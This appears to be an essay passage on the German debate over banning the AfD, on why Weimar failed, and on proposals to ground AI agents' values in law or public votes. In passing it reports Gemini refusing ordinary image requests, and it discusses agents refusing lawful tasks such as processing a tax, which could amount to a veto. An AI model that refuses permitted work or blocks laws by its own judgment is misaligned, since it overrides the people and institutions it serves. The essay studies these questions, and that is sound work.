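Germans are now debating whether to ban the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that leads national opinion polls. The domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist in May 2025, saying that the whole party showed contempt for human dignity, according to dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026). In February 2026 a Cologne court suspended the classification. According to news.at's *Chancen für AfD-Verbotsantrag stehen gut*, the court was sufficiently sure that some people in the AfD were working against the democratic order, but not that they shaped the party as a whole. The main hearing is due to begin in March 2027.

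The Society for Civil Rights, a campaign group, published its own study in June 2026. According to the International Bar Association's *Germany reckons with constitutional power to ban parties following AfD election victory*, the study drew on more than three million pieces of data and concluded that an application to ban the AfD would probably succeed. The Society accused the party of planning to use the criminal law against opponents, and named five groups whose dignity it said the party would violate in power. More than 1,000 lawyers and legal scholars then called for an application.

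In September the AfD won 43% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt and came within three seats of a majority. The state parliament was due to vote on 8 December on whether to make Ulrich Siegmund the party's first state premier. According to Reuters' *Germany’s far-right AfD seeks to install its first state premier, cementing rise*, the AfD rejects the far-right label and accuses the security services of political interference.

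Only the federal government or one of the two chambers of parliament can apply for a ban on the AfD. The vice-chancellor, Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, says that applying would be a democratic duty if the legal conditions are met. caleaeuropeana.ro's *Vicecancelarul Germaniei solicită verificarea condițiilor pentru inițierea procedurii de interzicere* reports that he links his refusal to work with the party to the collapse of Weimar. Most leading Christian Democrats oppose applying. Their parliamentary leader, Thorsten Frei, fears that a failed application would give the AfD a seal of approval, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesjustizministerin Hubig (SPD) dringt auf Klarheit über AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). In a May 2026 poll that Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites, 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

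Germany's Constitutional Court has banned only two parties, a neo-Nazi one in 1952 and the Communists in 1956, and neither had much support. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD, which it considered hostile to the constitution but too weak to achieve its aims. So the court will ban a party only if it is strong enough that it might achieve its aims. By then the party could have millions of voters, who may see a ban as a way of cancelling an election and doubt the court's moral authority to impose it.

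The AfD's opponents are also preparing for it in other ways. State interior ministers used to need a unanimous vote for joint decisions, but dpa-AFX reports that 13 of the 16 can now outvote the rest, so that an AfD minister could not block them. The federal parliament has also approved rules for limiting intelligence cooperation with individual states. These may be sensible precautions against a party that would abuse its position, but they are also examples of Schmitt's premium, because people in office have changed the rules shortly before a rival might benefit from them. They differ from Papen's methods mainly in that independent courts can still rule against the government, as the one in Cologne did.

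### What failed in 1933?

Hindenburg had the power to appoint Hitler in 1933, and in some respects correct procedure helped the Nazis. In March 1920, rebel troops had seized Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on them, but workers went on strike, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. Kapp had plainly broken the law, so everyone could see when to resist, as in Weingast's model. Hitler was a lawful chancellor in 1933, and most officials carried out his orders.

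The balance of force had also shifted toward the Nazis. Within weeks of Hitler's appointment, they had sworn in tens of thousands of their own men as auxiliary police in Prussia. A general strike was much harder with about six million people out of work, and Communists and Social Democrats, who might have resisted together, regarded each other as enemies. The army had only 100,000 men. It could probably still have stopped Hitler early in 1933, but its leaders didn't want to.

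That reluctance suggests that people stopped believing in the Weimar Republic before it lost the means to defend itself. The three parties that had founded it won 76% of the vote in January 1919 and about 35% in July 1932. By then parliament had almost stopped legislating. It passed five laws that year, while the president issued at least 60 emergency decrees. When the republic needed defending, too few people with any power thought it was worth a personal sacrifice.

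This fits the last premise of the five-premise argument, that compliance shifts with power once belief in a legal order has gone. It gives less support to the idea that Germans stopped believing in their legal order because nobody could supply a normative basis for law. Defeat, inflation and unemployment are more likely causes. The Nazis won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, when more than five million people were out of work. A better philosophical argument for obeying the constitution would probably have changed few of those votes.

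## Can AI systems take their values from law or from votes?

Kapp's coup failed in 1920 partly because senior civil servants ignored his orders. If AI agents had been doing their work, the result would have depended on how the agents' developers had built them to respond to an illegal order. An AI agent is a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, such as writing software, moving money or processing applications. Its developers have to decide which requests it should refuse, and people disagree about that as they do about assisted dying. Several groups have proposed that developers take the answers from existing law or from the public, so that they don't impose their own.

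### Agents that refuse illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, unlike what they call an "AI henchman". They worry most about governments, because immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits. Before a government used an agent in a sensitive role, they would require a test of whether it follows laws such as core constitutional and criminal law.

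AI researchers call an agent intent-aligned if it does what its user wants. A value-aligned agent also observes ethical limits, which the developer usually chooses. O'Keefe and colleagues think that intent alignment is not enough, since users may want terrible things, but that value alignment lets a narrow group impose its morality on everyone else. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw white couples. Google said it hadn't intended this, but many people concluded that the company's employees were building their politics into the product.

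O'Keefe and colleagues would rather take the limits from law. They say that in a republic law has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values", because bills need broad support to pass and courts check them against basic rights. People also mostly agree on where to find the law, and legal rules tend to be more precise than moral ones. Courts can settle disagreements about what a law means, but nobody has the authority to settle disagreements about ethics. This last point is close to Hobbes's argument for an arbitrator.

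The claim about legitimacy is comparative, so it can hold even if law's authority is in serious doubt. Someone who denies that Parliament may permit assisted dying will probably think a software company has even less right to decide. But the proposal only covers what agents must refuse. Where assisted dying is legal, a law-following agent may help a patient arrange it, but the proposal doesn't require it to. A nurse could decline on grounds of conscience, and somebody still has to decide whether an agent should. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that following the law won't always be enough, and they don't rule out agents that also reason about morality.

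### Borrowing law's legitimacy

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers can use the content of legal rules, the methods lawyers use to interpret them, and legal structures such as the duties that employees owe their employers. They treat compliance with law as a minimum that other ethical standards can add to. They say the approach's advantages "derive primarily from the public legitimacy of law and its institutional processes".

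The case for law's legitimacy has two parts. The first is that lawmaking in a democracy is, at least in principle, open and accountable, which is a reason to think that law has justified authority. The second is that legal institutions have broad public support, but that is perceived legitimacy, and it can fall quickly, as it did for the US Supreme Court. An AI agent doesn't need either kind of legitimacy to follow the law if its training has worked, but the people who live with its decisions need a reason to accept them. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats why AI agents should be law-abiding as a question that the new field still has to answer.

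Developers also have to decide whose law an agent should follow. Suppose a woman in Texas asks an agent to order abortion pills from a doctor in New York, where officials have refused to enforce a Texas penalty for sending them. Kolt and colleagues list several possible tests, such as where the agent operates, where its servers are, and where its developer or user is. Established legal principles address such conflicts, but those principles won't satisfy everyone when the two states reject each other's claims. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

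### Evil laws and ordinary ones

Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. On slavery, they cite Cover's study of the judges who sent fugitives back. An agent that simply followed the law in the 1850s would have sent fugitives back more consistently than any of those judges. Kolt and colleagues find other cases harder, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through elections. They also warn that if developers let systems choose which laws to follow, the law might no longer apply equally to everyone, and the rule of law could erode.

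The standard for making exceptions can't be the legitimacy of the process, because Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 in the ordinary way. Kolt and colleagues are surely right about slavery, but they rely on a moral judgment that they don't derive from law. Their exception resembles Radbruch's formula, but a developer or a machine would apply it instead of a higher court.

One proposal is that AI systems fall back on universal human rights in international law when national law violates them. Governments have already written down and agreed to these rights, so developers don't have to invent a standard, and international law now forbids slavery and genocide. But the fallback works best against evils that most governments have already condemned. An AI system in 1850 would have found no general treaty against slavery.

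International human rights law also gives little help with assisted dying. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2002 that the right to life does not include a right to die, and in 2022 that it does not stop a country from allowing euthanasia with safeguards. An agent that consulted these rulings would mostly have to go back to national law. In much of the world, no international court can rule on whether a national law violates human rights, so the agent or its developer would often have to decide.

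Exceptions also matter more when a machine makes them. The Nazi authorities could retire Lothar Kreyssig and find another judge. If every copy of a widely used system refused to process a tax, the government might be unable to collect it, even though no legislature had repealed it and no court had struck it down. Refusing to take part threatens the law less than working against it, but at that scale even a refusal could amount to a veto.

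Perfect obedience to ordinary laws has its own problems. O'Keefe and colleagues think agents should sometimes be able to act in ways they predict may be unlawful, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. More than forty scholars discussed this at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could also give rarely enforced rules much more effect than legislators intended. The participants did not widely agree on how strictly agents should obey the law, and developers who have to decide this face Alexander's gap between rule and reason.

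### The letter and the spirit

Suppose a law allows assisted dying only if two doctors certify that the patient has less than six months to live. A clinic tells its AI agent to get patients approved as fast as possible. The agent could obey the letter of the law by sending everyone to the same two doctors, who have never refused anyone. To obey the law's spirit, the agent has to know what the certificates are for. Some legislators may have wanted to prevent mistaken diagnoses, and others to keep the number of deaths low.

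Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the choice between following the letter and the spirit of the law undermines the case for preferring law to values. An agent that follows the letter may defeat the law's purpose, but one that follows the spirit needs moral or social reasoning to work out that purpose, so the approach "collapses back into value alignment". Hernandez Delgado adds that law only partly reflects public consensus, because it can lag behind social change and embody the biases of dominant groups.

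"Collapses" seems too strong, because an agent can work out what a legislature was trying to do without sharing its aims. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to do this descriptive reasoning. But sometimes the lawmakers had conflicting purposes, or wrote a word like "dignity" into the constitution and left others to argue about its meaning. Then no fact about their aims settles the question, and Hernandez Delgado's objection holds. The workshop report raises the question of whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and acknowledges that developers would be making explicit decisions about values.

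An agent could instead predict how a court would rule, which would leave the judgment to people with authority to make it. O'Keefe and colleagues find this appealing, but some rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court. The agent's prediction would also have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge. And if agents followed judges this closely, a single district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. To reduce this risk, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country hear such disputes first.

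In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) argues that legal theorists and AI researchers face the same problem. In a new case, a judge's precedents or an AI model's training data may support several answers, so the judge or model needs values to choose between them. Caputo compares Dworkin's view of judging, in which judges rely on moral principles, with Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles. He also compares Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy with attempts to guide models using collections of decided cases.

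If Caputo is right, AI developers inherit the disagreements of legal theory along with its methods. MacIntyre's complaint that Americans have no shared first principles for the Supreme Court to invoke applies equally to a chatbot's constitution. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Lecture I* (2024), describes the first constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. It mixed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with others from Apple's terms of service without ranking them, so the model had to do most of the interpreting. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 revision doesn't incorporate such legal texts and tries to give more guidance on conflicts. A judge also holds office under rules that the public can change, whereas a company decides which model to release.

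### Obedience without a choice

Lazar thinks that people who live under any power need a reasonable chance to resist it when other checks fail. Law usually gives them this chance because it depends on people deciding to comply. He imagines an online city called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible. Its residents have no duty to obey because they can't disobey, but they can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide what is possible. The designers no longer need to give people on the losing side a reason to comply, but they haven't shown that they have any authority over those people.

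Kolt, Lazar and colleagues count it as an advantage that law can be resisted. They warn that AI systems that never resisted the law, or never questioned entrenched interpretations of it, could create even harder problems. German history suggests what these might be. Law-following agents would probably have refused to work for Kapp, whose seizure of power was plainly illegal, but after the Enabling Act they might well have worked for Hitler, as most officials did.

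AI systems may also help to make the law they are supposed to follow. Kolt and colleagues discuss systems that draft legislation, interpret statutes and write judicial opinions. They fear a circular process in which AI systems in effect write their own law, much as an industry can capture its regulator. Habermas thought law was legitimate precisely because the people subject to it were also its authors, so the circularity alone is not the problem. But citizens have a claim to a say in the rules they live under, whereas Kolt and colleagues think AI systems lack the authority to make law. They suggest limiting what AI does in lawmaking and leaving the important decisions to people. These limits may not achieve much if legislators vote on bills that only the AI has read closely.

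### A constitution by online vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public how a chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because including them had caused data problems in a pilot. Participants voted on short statements on an online platform called Polis, and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

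The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they thought a constitution couldn't achieve, leaving 275 statements. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

To combine the votes, software sorted participants into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers then estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement and multiplied the two shares. They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. The paper gives the groups 708 and 386 members, which is more than 1,002 in total, but its figures still show how the method works. Here are two imaginary statements:

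| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |
| Statement 2 | 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | Dropped |

Both statements have the same overall support, but the second fails because it is less popular with the smaller group. A statement can pass only if at least 72% of each group agrees with it. This rule stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. It gives much less protection to a minority too small for the software to identify as a group, such as the 5% of people who might object on religious grounds.

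The method handles disagreement by leaving out whatever divides the groups. If a statement and its opposite both fail, the constitution doesn't cover the subject, but the chatbot still has to respond when someone asks about it. Its response then depends on the constitution's other principles and on the rest of its training, which the company controls. Participants also voted on each statement separately and never on the finished list, so, as in the doctrinal paradox, they could have supported every item and still rejected the whole.

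Huang and colleagues acknowledge how much they had to decide themselves. They wrote the 21 statements that started the discussion, basing seven of them on Anthropic's principles. They chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less social bias on nine measures and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question positively where the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the public's model followed the public's principles.

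### Who decides what the answers change?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, with a third in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. The researchers didn't ask participants to comment on the Model Spec itself.

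An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of an ambiguous document. OpenAI admits that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading, so the training may account for some of the agreement.

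Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that participants hadn't considered. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI said in advance that it would be less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the document. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The study focused on shared preferences and left disagreements between people for later research, though OpenAI suggested it might one day offer several sets of defaults for people with different values.

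There were often good reasons for this caution. Someone ranking a single answer may not think about what would happen if millions of people received similar ones, but a reviewer should. Still, the participants were advising OpenAI, not voting. Lazar distinguishes what power is used for, how it is used and who has the right to use it. He thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, often decides well and follows impeccable procedures, but lacks authority because Facebook created it unilaterally. The same objection applies to both experiments, because the companies decided how far the public's influence on the models went.

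The companies have not abandoned this approach. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of AI. But in 2026 Kolt and colleagues still treated these two projects as exceptions and wrote that most alignment methods give the public no meaningful role.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had only 99 members, a tenth as many as either experiment, and it also lacked the final say. But its recommendations went to an elected parliament and then to every voter in the country. An AI company could move closer to that process by promising to adopt whatever the public approves. It would still choose the questions and the participants, and it could break its promise unless a law bound it to the result.
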